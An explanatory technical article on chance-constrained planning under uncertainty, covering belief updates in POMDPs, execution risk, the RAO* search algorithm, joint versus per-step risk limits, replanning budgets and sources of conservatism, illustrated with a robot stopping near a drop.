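# Chance constraints on beliefs: limiting the probability of failure when an agent is uncertain

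## Beliefs, point estimates and limits on the chance of failure

Chance-constrained planning is a method for choosing actions under uncertainty. Someone sets a limit on the probability of failure, such as 1%, and the planner looks for the plan with the best expected result within that limit. An agent that cannot observe everything that matters has to compute this probability from a *belief*, here meaning a probability distribution over the things it cannot observe directly. The method began in industrial scheduling in the 1950s. Engineers have since used it to plan paths for aircraft, spacecraft and robots, and it could in principle limit the risks taken by an agent that is unsure what its users want.

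The simpler practice is to act on a *point estimate*, a single best guess such as the mean or the most probable value, and treat it as the truth. Suppose a robot plans to drive forward and stop near a drop. It estimates that it will stop 1.0 m from the edge, and the error of that estimate follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A planner that uses only the point estimate finds that the stopping place is on solid ground and approves the plan without computing any risk. Under the belief, however, the edge is only two standard deviations from the mean, so the robot goes over it about 2.3% of the time. To keep the chance of failure within a limit of 1%, the robot has to plan to stop at least about 1.16 m from the edge.

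### How observations change a belief

The *state* is a description of the situation that is complete enough to predict what each action will lead to. A *hidden state* is one that the agent cannot read directly from its sensors. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth. The mean of those floors is a poor guide to where the robot is. The most probable floor is a better guess, but it leaves out how uncertain the robot is, and a very uncertain robot may do better to look for a landmark than to head for its goal.

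A belief b assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state s. When the agent takes an action a and then receives an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [ Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum in brackets is the probability of being in state s′ after action a, given the old belief, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads from state s to s′. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o if the new state is s′, raises the relative probability of states that fit the sensor data. Dividing by P(o | a, b), the overall probability of o, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

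Kaelbling and colleagues apply the formula to a corridor of four cells, with a goal in cell 3. The robot recognises the goal when it is in that cell, but the other cells look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and the robot stays put if it hits an end wall. At first the robot is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not observe the goal. The move alone would give the four cells probabilities of 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. Not observing the goal rules out cell 3, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the robot moves east again and still does not observe the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has learned a good deal from not observing the goal, but it can never be certain of its cell this way, because any of its moves may have failed.

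The update is shorter for the robot at the drop, because a Gaussian belief and a Gaussian measurement combine into another Gaussian belief, and their precisions (one divided by the squared standard deviation) add. Suppose a rangefinder with an error of 0.1 m measures the stopping place as 0.9 m from the edge. The old belief has a precision of 4 and the reading has a precision of 100, so the new belief has a mean of 0.90 m and a standard deviation of just under 0.1 m. The estimate is now nearer the drop, but the robot has almost no chance of going over, because the edge is more than nine standard deviations away. A planner that kept only the mean would rate the plan slightly worse than before.

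### Making decisions from beliefs

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is the standard model of an agent in this position. It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the probabilities T and O from the update formula, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's actions.

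In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent knows the state, and a policy maps each state to an action. A POMDP agent doesn't know the state. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, if the office robot chose each action from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. The agent therefore needs memory, and a properly computed belief is enough, because nothing else in the history of actions and observations would add information about the current state.

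Because of that result, the belief itself can be treated as the state, and most of the later methods rely on this. The agent always knows its own belief, so the POMDP becomes an ordinary decision process with no hidden state. The next belief after an action is random because the agent cannot know in advance which observation it will receive. Once the observation arrives, the update formula determines the new belief. The reward for taking action a with belief b is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). However, even the four-cell corridor has infinitely many possible beliefs, and exact solutions quickly become hard to compute.

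Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this reward looks odd, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief matches the true probabilities of the states as long as the model behind it is correct. Every probability of failure that a planner computes depends on the same condition. If the robot's real error were 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m, a stop at an estimated 1.16 m would send it over the edge 4.8% of the time, although its planner had computed a 1% chance.

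*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) defines failure with a *failure set* F, which contains every pair of state and action that counts as a failure. The immediate chance of failure is the total probability that the belief gives to states where the chosen action would count as a failure. For the robot, this is the area under the bell curve past the edge.

### The chance constraint

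With these pieces in place, the chance-constrained problem takes two lines. From an initial belief b₀, find the policy that will

maximise the expected sum of (discounted) rewards, given b₀

subject to P(the agent ever enters F | b₀) ≤ Δ

The number Δ is the *risk bound*. The probability on the left of the inequality is the policy's *execution risk*. It covers the whole run, not only the next step.

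The idea of such a limit comes from work on scheduling heating oil. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) recounts how Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and their colleague Symonds set out to schedule production, storage and distribution for Standard Oil of New Jersey, whose customers' demand varied with the weather. They first modelled the problem as a game against nature. The solution was to prepare for the worst weather an opponent could choose, but this "clairvoyant malevolence" did not seem to suit the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but demand in some winters could exceed its resources, and had done so several times. They therefore looked for a way to express a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* described the scheduling model in 1958,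 and Charnes and Cooper published the general method a year later in *Chance-Constrained Programming*.

A probability inside a constraint is awkward for a computer that solves for ordinary numbers. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, showed that under certain conditions one can replace the problem with one that contains no random quantities. The robot's case is about the simplest there is. Call the true distance to the edge x, its mean m and its standard deviation σ. Failure means x < 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ gives a standard Gaussian variable, so

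P(x < 0) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below y. For m = 1.0 and σ = 0.5 the result is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The requirement Φ(−m/σ) ≤ Δ holds exactly when

m ≥ z × σ

where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability Δ. For a risk bound of 1%, z is 2.326, and multiplying by 0.5 m gives the 1.16 m from the beginning. With an error of 0.1 m the same limit asks for only 0.23 m. The planner can now drop the probability and keep the obstacle, with a margin around it that shrinks as the robot's knowledge improves.

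Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, prove the same rule for a vehicle moving in several dimensions near a straight boundary. In this case σ is the spread of the position error perpendicular to the boundary, and error parallel to it does not affect the margin. Their example is a small passenger aircraft whose travellers accept at most a 0.001% risk of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. For the robot at the drop, the same limit would give z = 4.26 and a distance of 2.13 m. Cutting the permitted risk a thousandfold less than doubles the margin because the Gaussian has thin tails. A belief that gave more weight to large errors would require a much larger margin.

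### One limit for each danger, or one for all

If the robot is on a ledge with a drop on either side, *individual* chance constraints set a separate limit on the probability of falling off each side. With a limit of 1% per side, the robot's estimated distance from each edge must be at least 1.16 m, so the ledge must be at least 2.33 m wide. But a robot in the middle of a ledge that wide has a 2% chance of falling off one side or the other. A *joint* chance constraint limits the probability of any failure. To meet a joint limit of 1% in the middle of the ledge, the robot can have only a 0.5% chance of falling off each side, which raises the required distance to 1.29 m and the minimum width to 2.58 m.

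The gap widens with the number of constraints. *Chance-constraint method* (Li, 2015) gives the example of a pension fund that must make payments for 15 years out of three types of bonds. Individual constraints keep the cash balance above zero with high confidence in each year, but the fund may well run short in at least one of them. With a limit of 5% a year, for instance, the chance of at least one shortfall could be from 5% to 75%, depending on how often shortfalls in different years occur together. In Li's example, a joint constraint shifts purchases further towards short-term bonds and leaves less cash at the end.

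For safety, people nearly always want the joint form, because they care whether a robot stays safe for its whole run and not just at one step. But it is much harder to compute, since the probability involves many quantities at once and in general has no closed formula. In *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965), Miller and Wagner found that for many common distributions the joint constraint lacks the concave shape that standard solvers require. They also found that taking logarithms makes it concave for an important class of these distributions, but only when the random quantities are the limits themselves and not the coefficients.

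A designer can also mix the two forms by setting a separate joint limit for each group of requirements. In a more detailed version of the flight from Provincetown to Bedford, Ono and colleagues allow the aircraft at most a 1% chance of missing a scenic area or failing to land where it should, and at most a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or a no-fly zone.

Any of these limits may be impossible to meet. On a ledge 2 m wide, with an error of 0.5 m, the robot has a 4.6% risk of falling even if it stands in the middle, so a 1% limit leaves it no permitted place to stop. *Terminal Matters* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a required probability of reaching the goal. If the requirement is too high, the planner may find no plan, and if it is too low, the planner may settle for a poor one. The paper's solution is to drop the hard threshold for the goal and have the planner keep raising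 a lower bound on the probability of reaching it. This works for reaching a goal, but when the danger is a fall, even the best plan the planner can find may be far too risky. An answer of "no acceptable plan" is then useful, provided that the robot has somewhere safe to wait.

### Means, penalties and worst cases

Planning with the mean can lead to a much higher chance of failure than 2.3%, because planners optimise. Ono and colleagues observe that the optimal plan typically lies on the boundary of one or more of its constraints. If the robot's shortest route runs beside the drop, a planner that uses only the mean will put the route along the edge, where the chance of being on the wrong side is close to 50%. It will do so whether the error is 0.5 m or 0.1 m.

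A more common approach to safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails. Suppose that stopping at the 1.0 m mark completes a job worth 1 unit and that the penalty for a fall is 100. The expected penalty is 2.3 units, so the robot declines. If the job were worth 5 units, the robot would go ahead at the same risk. It accepts any probability of falling that is less than the value of the job divided by the penalty. Ono and colleagues therefore hold that neither penalties nor limits on expected cost can guarantee a bound on the probability of failure. A 1% chance of losing 100 units has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 1. In practice, designers adjust the penalty until the behaviour looks right. A chance constraint lets them state the target directly, as aviation and finance already do, and Moss and colleagues consider this its main attraction.

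There is a good argument for penalties, though. If someone can quantify the harm of a failure, ordinary decision theory recommends weighing it against the gain. A chance constraint with a 1% limit forbids a plan with a 1.1% chance of failure and allows one with a 0.9% chance, however much either would achieve, and it treats a fall of ten centimetres like a fall of ten metres. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, a critique from 1981, compares the method with models that include the cost of putting things right after a shortfall, and finds it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The objection is strongest for something like heating oil, where a supplier that runs short can buy more at a price, and weaker where the failure can't be undone and nobody agrees how bad it would be.

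In worst-case planning, the designer specifies a set of possible errors, without probabilities, and the plan must work for all of them. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011) note in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* that earlier work on path planning took this form, and they replace the set with a distribution. If the set includes every error that can occur, the plan is guaranteed to work. But a Gaussian error has no largest value, so the designer has to choose a cutoff. A cutoff at four standard deviations keeps the robot 2.0 m from the edge, and a cutoff at six keeps it 3.0 m away. Worst-case planning also gives rare errors within the set as much weight as common ones.

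The table gives the smallest estimated distance at which each rule lets the robot stop.

| Rule | Error of 0.5 m | Error of 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on solid ground | just above 0 m | just above 0 m |
| Penalty of 100, job worth 5 | 0.82 m | 0.16 m |
| Penalty of 100, job worth 1 | 1.16 m | 0.23 m |
| Chance constraint, Δ = 1% | 1.16 m | 0.23 m |
| Chance constraint, Δ = 0.1% | 1.55 m | 0.31 m |
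| Worst case within four standard deviations | 2.00 m | 0.40 m |

### Unknowns other than position

The same mathematics applies when the hidden quantity is something other than a position. Suppose the robot knows that it is exactly 2.0 m from the drop, but not how slippery the floor is. If its belief about its stopping distance has a mean of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, then the remaining gap also has a mean of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so the risk is again 2.3%.

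The risk over repeated attempts depends on whether the uncertainty comes from fresh errors or from friction that stays the same each time. If each attempt carried a 2.3% chance of a fall from fresh, independent errors, the chance of at least one fall in ten attempts would be about 21%. If the only uncertainty is about a fixed floor, ten identical attempts carry the same 2.3% risk as one, because a robot that can stop on that floor once can stop on it every time. The robot can also update its belief about the floor after braking safely on the first attempt.

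*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) studies this kind of problem, in which the controller can measure the state but has only a belief about some fixed parameter. In the paper's simulations, a robot arm pushes an object into a partly filled slot whose exact position it has to infer from camera images. The proposed controller succeeded without a contact violation in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for a risk-neutral version and 50% for a chance-constrained planner that used a point estimate of the slot. The proposed controller also limits CVaR, the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases, instead of the plain probability of failure, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the belief. Still, it shows that a chance constraint brings little benefit when the planner has already discarded most of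 the uncertainty that the constraint should limit.

People's intentions are unknowns of this sort too. A pedestrian at the kerb may or may not mean to cross, and a driver's belief about it is a pair of probabilities, not a bell curve. The margin rule no longer applies, but the constraint does. The agent adds up the probabilities of all the possibilities under which the action would be a failure, and compares the total with Δ. The same method works when the unknown is someone's goal, and the general form of that case is a belief over whole reward functions, called a reward posterior. Suppose a household robot is told to clear a desk, and believes there is a 97% chance that its owner wants the loose papers thrown out and a 3% chance that the owner wants to keep them. If it acts on the most probable meaning, it throws them out. Under a 1% limit on the chance of destroying something the owner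 wants, it can't do that until it has better evidence, which it could get by asking.

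## Mathematical results on risk over a sequence of decisions

A planner can compute the execution risk of a policy by working backwards from the last step. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived the rule for doing this in a POMDP and used it in their search algorithm, RAO\*.

### Risk now and risk later

Let r(b) be the chance that the current step ends in failure when the agent has belief b, and let er(b) be the execution risk from that point on. To complete the run, the agent has to survive this step and then all the later ones, so

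1 − er(b) = (1 − r(b)) × P(no later failure | survives now)

Rearranging gives

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × P(later failure | survives now)

The last probability depends on an observation that the agent hasn't received yet. The planner therefore computes the execution risk after each possible observation o and takes the average:

P(later failure | survives now) = Σₒ P(o | survives now) × er(bₒ)

To find the later belief bₒ, the planner removes the cases in which the agent fails, rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, and updates the result with o. It must also compute the probability of each observation from the surviving cases. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019) explain in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* that failure ends the run, so an agent that is still choosing actions cannot have failed earlier. At the last step, er(b) equals r(b) because no steps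 follow.

Suppose the robot has to drive two stretches beside a drop, and believes there is a 10% chance that the floor is icy. On ice it goes over the edge on 20% of stretches, and on a dry floor it never does. After the first stretch, a sensor may give an ice warning. It does so 75% of the time on ice and 10% of the time on a dry floor. In 1,000 typical runs the floor is icy in 100, and the robot falls on the first stretch in 20 of those. The other 980 runs divide like this:

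| Sensor after the first stretch | Runs on ice | Runs on a dry floor | Chance of ice | Risk on the second stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60 | 90 | 40% | 8% |
| No warning | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | 0.48% |

If the robot drives on whatever the sensor shows, its average later risk is (150/980) × 8% + (830/980) × 0.48%, or 1.63%. The execution risk is then 2% + 98% × 1.63% = 3.6%. Counting falls gives the same answer, since 20 of 1,000 runs end in a fall on the first stretch and 16 on the second. If the robot stops whenever it gets a warning, only 4 runs end in a fall on the second stretch, and the execution risk drops to 2.4%. Under a 3% limit, the robot may therefore set out only if its policy is to stop when warned. The sensor lowers the risk only because the policy responds to its warnings.

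Planners often use the rule in the form p + (1 − p)p′, where p is the risk now and p′ the risk later. This is exact without assuming independence, as long as p′ is the chance of failing later *given* survival now. In the example, p is 2% and p′ is 1.63%. A planner that did not update its belief after surviving the first stretch would still put the chance of ice at 10%, use 2% for p′ and get 3.96%. That figure would be right only if surviving the first stretch gave no information about the risk on the second. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) extends the rule to many steps by multiplying the survival probabilities along each possible sequence of beliefs and then averaging over the sequences. Each belief in a sequence must also be conditioned on survival up to that point.

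Assuming independence overstated the risk on the icy floor, but it can also understate it. Suppose a robot has to step on every board of a 100-board bridge, and exactly one board is rotten, but the robot has no idea which. Each board has a 1% chance of being rotten. Treating the boards as independent gives a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but the robot is certain to fall. Updating the belief after each safe step gives the correct risk, because the chance that the next board is rotten rises with each sound board, reaching 2% after 50.

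### Searching for the best policy within the limit

RAO\* searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the limit on the probability of failure. It builds a graph of beliefs, starting from the initial belief. Each action at a belief leads to a set of new beliefs, one for each possible observation. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which describes the method for driving, calls this graph a hypergraph.

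The search keeps a best partial policy and repeatedly extends it. It picks a belief at the edge of the graph, works out which beliefs each action could lead to, and estimates the future reward and execution risk of each new belief. It must never underestimate the reward or overestimate the risk. A simple risk estimate counts only the immediate risk and ignores any later risk. The algorithm then passes both estimates back towards the initial belief, selects at each belief the best action that the risk limit still seems to allow, and repeats until the chosen policy has no unexplored beliefs.

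The risk estimates let it drop bad branches early. If the limit at a belief is Δ and the immediate risk is r, the formula for execution risk leaves an average of at most

(Δ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

for the later risk. For the robot with a 3% limit this is 1.02%. In the 1,000 runs, the limit allows 30 falls and the first stretch uses 20. Even if the robot stopped in every run without a warning, so that all 10 remaining falls were available for the 150 runs with one, the risk after a warning could be at most 6.7%. Driving on carries 8%, so the search can discard that option without looking at the rest of the policy.

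An action can pass this test and still be unacceptable, because several branches may each pass on the assumption that the others take almost no risk, yet together exceed the limit. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) make this point about RAO\* in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, and note that the planner still has to check every action it keeps.

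Santana and colleagues state that RAO\* produces policies that are optimal among deterministic ones, which never choose an action at random, over a fixed number of steps. The argument depends on the optimistic estimates. The search discards a branch only when no continuation could meet the limit, and it selects the leading policy only when that policy's actual reward is at least as high as the optimistic estimate for any other policy.

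RAO\* can underestimate risk if its search stops early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) constructs a small problem with a risk limit of 2/3 in which RAO\* stops before exploring one of the states. It counts the unexplored state as free of risk, so an action that may lead there looks acceptable, even though every deterministic policy that takes this action has a risk of 3/4. An agent that may have to act before the search finishes needs an upper estimate of the risk, but RAO\* uses a lower one.

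Khonji and colleagues point out that a policy may use up its whole risk allowance on rewarding early actions and have none left for the remaining steps. They report that one can construct problems in which RAO\* returns "infeasible" even though a full-length solution exists.

The graph also grows very fast. With four actions and three possible observations at each step, there are 628 histories ending in an action over three steps, and about 22.5 billion over ten. The number of policies is larger still. Over three steps, a policy specifies one of four actions at each of 13 points, so there are about 67 million policies. According to *Vulcan* (2018), RAO\* may have to recompute its best policy whenever new states join the graph, and in the worst case it goes through every policy. Good estimates of reward and risk avoid much of this work, but they are hard to obtain in an unfamiliar environment.

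Part of the difficulty comes from the constraint itself. Without it, a planner with a short, fixed horizon can choose the best action in each branch separately, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With a limit on total risk, the choices depend on each other, because risk taken after one observation leaves less risk available after another. Khonji and colleagues prove that the constrained problem is NP-hard even with two steps and no hidden state, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of picking the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with reward as the value and risk as the weight.

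They also give an approximation algorithm that rounds the rewards but leaves the risks exact, so its policy stays within the risk limit and comes within a chosen fraction of the best possible reward. The running time is polynomial in the number of histories. This helps with the knapsack part of the problem, but the number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Limits on what the agent may come to believe

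A chance constraint at the start of a run limits the probability of failure averaged over everything the agent might observe. If the robot's limit were 4% instead of 3%, it could drive on whether or not it received a warning, because its overall risk would be 3.6%. But after a warning, it would knowingly take an 8% risk on the second stretch when it could have stopped.

Zhitnikov and Indelman object to this averaging. They acknowledge that RAO\* partly fixes the problem by applying a limit again at each later belief from which the agent acts. If the robot must meet the 4% limit again when the warning comes, it has to stop. But the averaging still happens within each later limit, which Zhitnikov and Indelman illustrate with a single action.

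In the example, the required probability of safety is 0.7, which corresponds to a risk bound Δ of 0.3. After the action, the agent will receive one of three equally likely observations, which would make its probability of being safe 0.1, 1 and 1 respectively. The average is exactly 0.7, so the action meets the requirement, although one time in three the agent will conclude that it is 90% likely to be in an unsafe state.

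They propose to put the limit on the beliefs themselves:

P( at every step, the agent's belief gives a probability of at least δ to being safe ) ≥ 1 − ε

The outer probability is taken over the possible sequences of observations. The threshold δ is the minimum probability of safety required of each belief, and ε is the share of sequences in which the agent may fall short of it. With δ = 0.7 and ε = 0, the action in the example fails because the first of the three beliefs is far below the threshold. It would pass only if ε were at least 1/3. An action that left the agent 70% safe after each of the three observations would lead to failure just as often but pass both tests.

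As an alternative to requiring a probability of safety at each belief, Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest limiting the CVaR of how far the robot might be inside an obstacle. This accounts for a small chance of a very deep collision.

Their constraint is also easier to check when ε is 0. As soon as the planner finds one possible belief below the threshold, it can discard the action that led there. A chance constraint takes more computation, since the planner has to average over surviving cases for the risk and over all cases for the reward. With their constraint, every action left satisfies it, but only for the sample of future observations that the planner checked. If 1% of future observations lead to an unsafe belief, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

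There is a strong case for the original constraint, though. In the three-observation example, the agent fails 30% of the time under either description, and the alarming observation only reveals what has already happened. Without the sensor, the agent's belief after the action is 70% safe, which satisfies the new constraint. Adding a sensor therefore makes the planner reject an action it would otherwise allow, even though the action is equally dangerous either way. The problem is worst with a perfect sensor that always shows whether the agent has failed. Every belief is then either 0% or 100% safe, and with ε = 0 the constraint forbids any risky action. With a larger ε, it becomes an ordinary chance constraint whose limit is ε.

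Over a long run, the constraint on beliefs can be less strict than the original chance constraint. Suppose each of 100 steps carries an independent 1% chance of a collision that does not stop the robot, and the sensors reveal nothing about collisions. Every belief is 99% safe, so the plan satisfies the constraint on beliefs with δ = 0.99 and ε = 0, although the chance of at least one collision is 63%. Zhitnikov and Indelman consider it a drawback of the original chance constraint that it becomes harder to satisfy as the horizon grows. This is unavoidable for a joint limit, because more steps give more chances to fail. They acknowledge one advantage of the original constraint, which is that it carries only the safe part of a belief forward and so doesn't continue a path on which the agent has already failed.

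Execution risk is what matters to someone who wants a vehicle to crash in fewer than 1% of its journeys. The objection is strongest when the agent learns of the danger in time to respond, as the robot does when it gets the ice warning. Limiting the risk at each later belief addresses that case directly.

### Replanning with a fresh allowance

Most robots carry out only the first step or two of a plan before updating their beliefs and planning again. If each new plan is allowed a 1% risk of failure, the calculation does not include the risks already taken.

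Suppose an agent replans 100 times, and each time takes the full 1% risk of failure it is allowed before replanning again. If the risks are independent, its chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of failing at some point even though every plan met the 1% limit. The total is usually lower, because the 1% limit on a ten-step plan covers all ten steps, and the agent may replan after the first.

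Dependence between the stages also changes the total risk, but updating the belief correctly captures much of this effect. Under a 1% limit, the robot on the bridge would stop after one sound board, because the risk on the next is 1/99. A planner that kept using its original belief would approve every board, and the robot would be certain to fall. In general, if the chance of failing before the next replan, given everything the agent has seen so far, is never more than 1%, the total risk over 100 replans cannot exceed 63%, whether or not the risks are independent.

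Alternatively, the designer can set a lifetime budget, which is one limit on risk for the whole run. After each stage, the agent plans with whatever is left. The formula that RAO\* uses to discard branches also gives the remainder. An agent with a 1% budget that survives a stage with a risk of 0.2% has (0.01 − 0.002) ÷ 0.998, or about 0.80%, for the rest of the run. After five such stages, it has almost nothing left.

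An agent that has used up its risk budget needs something safe to do. Khonji and colleagues therefore allow a plan to end early, as when an underwater glider abandons its survey and floats to the surface, which it can do at any time. A car in the middle of a motorway has no such option, so its planner would have to reserve some of the risk budget for getting off the road. If an agent runs indefinitely, any constant risk per stage, however small, eventually makes failure nearly certain, so the risk allowed at each stage has to keep shrinking.

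A risk budget must also set how much risk the agent may take after each observation. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that policies that are optimal under a limit on expected total cost, set once at the start, can violate Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan should still be optimal when the agent gets there. The robot with the 4% limit shows how this can happen with risk. Its original plan is to drive on after a warning, but if it replans after the warning with a 4% limit, it stops. If it keeps the 8% that the original plan set aside for this case, the total stays at 3.6%, but the robot must take a risk it would refuse in any new plan. Giving it the same remaining budget after either observation, 2.04%, keeps the total within the limit and makes the robot stop after a warning.

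Enwerem, Baras and Belta, whose simulated robot arm the previous section described, take the problem from the other end. Enwerem and colleagues keep a fixed safety level at each replan and ask what it implies for all of them together. Suppose that each time the controller plans, the predicted path is safe with probability at least β. Then the probability that all T predicted paths are safe is at least

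1 − T(1 − β)

This follows from the *union bound*, by which the chance that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. The result doesn't assume independence, but the guarantee soon becomes uninformative. With β = 0.90, it guarantees only a 10% chance of no failure over nine replans, and zero over ten. At the paper's highest setting, 0.95, the guarantee stays above zero for only 19 replans. The controller's planning steps are 50 milliseconds long, so this covers less than a second of motion. Enwerem and colleagues note that the true risk may be much lower, because successive plans overlap and tend to fail together.

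The formula can also be used to set the risk allowed at each replan from a limit on the total. To keep the total risk over 100 replans below 1%, the designer can allow 0.01% at each, which means β = 0.9999. That level would be very hard to verify with the paper's controller, which represents its belief with 16 samples. Even at β = 0.95, its estimate of the worst cases depends on a single sample. The paper states that the guarantee holds for the exact problem and not for the controller as implemented, because the controller relies on samples and replaces the strict constraint with a penalty for unsafe paths.

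### Guarantees when beliefs are Gaussian

A robot moving through open space has too many possible positions for a planner to search every action and observation. But if the motion is linear and all the errors are Gaussian, a mean and a covariance matrix (which gives the spread in each direction) completely describe the belief. Two papers from 2026 use this to prove more about planning among obstacles.

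*Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (Mazouz, Ho and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method that grows a tree of beliefs. The planner starts at the initial belief, extends a branch with a randomly chosen control, predicts the belief at its end, and keeps the branch if the chance of being inside an obstacle stays below the limit. It stops when a branch reaches the goal with high enough probability.

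At planning time the robot has no sensor readings from the journey, so the planner averages over all the readings it might get. The variance of the resulting expected belief is the variance of the error in the robot's position estimate plus the variance of the estimate itself around the planned path. If these have standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.4 m, the robot's true position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m around the path. A new reading reduces the first variance and increases the second by the same amount, so the total shrinks only as the controller steers the robot back towards the path. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise this kind of average, under which a plan may satisfy the chance constraint even if certain readings would put the robot close to a wall.

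Earlier belief-tree methods checked for collisions only at fixed moments. A robot can be safe at two successive checks but hit the corner of a building between them, and its uncertainty may grow while it waits for the next reading. Mazouz and colleagues check the whole interval between readings with a *belief barrier function*, whose sign shows whether the belief satisfies the chance constraint. Their limit on the probability of failure also covers the chance that the controller will command more than the motors can deliver. They prove that the method is correct and probabilistically complete, which means that if a suitable plan exists, the chance of finding it approaches 100% as the tree grows.

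The guarantee assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian noise of known size, a Kalman filter (the standard way to update a Gaussian belief), and convex obstacles with flat sides. It applies only to each instant separately, and the union bound cannot extend it to the whole path because a continuous path contains infinitely many instants.

A tree that has found no plan after an hour may need more time, so its failure is weak evidence that no plan exists. *PRISM* (Rose, Jewison and How, 2026) addresses this by building a reusable map of routes, and it guarantees an answer in finite time for a large class of problems. The robot first reduces the spread of its belief about its position while staying within its safe region. It then moves the mean to the goal as if there were no uncertainty, avoiding obstacles that the planner has enlarged to leave room for the remaining spread. A further step shortens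 the route by adjusting the mean and the spread together.

The proof that this works depends on a new result about when a controller can shrink the spread without hitting an obstacle or exceeding its motors' limits. PRISM's plans always satisfy its chance constraints. PRISM will also find a plan if the mean state is at rest at both the start and the goal, the initial spread is not too large, and the spread allowed at the goal is not too small. Some spread must be allowed at the goal because new noise enters at every step and no controller can remove all of it. In simulation, PRISM covered 100% of the easy and medium problems. In the hardest scenario, which violates the proof's conditions, it covered 97–100%, while every other method covered less than 45%.

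PRISM assumes linear dynamics that do not change over time, Gaussian noise, and a control law that responds to the robot's actual state. Its distributions therefore describe how the robot's path may vary from run to run, not uncertainty from imperfect sensing. For an agent that cannot fully observe its state, the result is weaker than the paper's use of the word "belief" suggests.

PRISM's limits apply to each step separately, so a designer who wants a joint limit has to divide it among the steps. By the union bound, a limit of 0.01% per step keeps the total risk over 100 steps to at most 1%. For the robot at the drop, with an error of 0.5 m, tightening the limit per step from 1% to 0.01% raises the required distance from 1.16 m to 1.86 m.

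## Sources of excess caution, compared by calculation

Dividing a joint limit of 1% evenly among 100 steps increased the robot's distance from the drop from 1.16 m to 1.86 m. The extra 0.70 m may be wasted. If the robot's position error stays the same all along the edge, the robot goes over at the first step or never, and 1.16 m would have kept the total risk at 1%. Control engineers call such waste *conservatism*. A conservative planner loses performance because it keeps the real failure rate further below the limit than required or rejects plans that are safe. The effect of each of the several causes can be measured in metres for a robot with a position error of 0.5 m.

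### Adding up risks along a path

Most planners calculate the risk of a path from the risks at a series of waypoints. The simplest way is to add them, using the union bound (*Boole's inequality*). The sum is exact only if no two failures can happen together.

Suppose a path has 50 waypoints, each with a 1% risk of failure, and a robot that fails at one fails at all of them. The true risk of the path is 1%, but adding the risks gives 50%. A planner that treats the waypoints as independent gets 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Assuming independence can also understate the risk, as it did on the bridge with one rotten board, but adding the risks never understates the combined risk at the waypoints.

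*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) shows that both formulas eventually give useless estimates as a planner checks more waypoints along a path. A Gaussian error has no largest value, so the chance of collision at every point on a given path is at least some small positive number ε. With k waypoints, the sum of the risks is at least kε, which grows without limit, and the formula for independent risks gives at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches 1. This happens whatever the true risk is, so a planner that keeps adding waypoints eventually rejects every path.

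Using few waypoints does not solve this problem, because the robot may hit something between them. Adding the risks at the waypoints is a safe way to combine them, but it does not account for collisions between waypoints or for shortcuts in computing each waypoint's risk, such as considering only the nearest obstacle.

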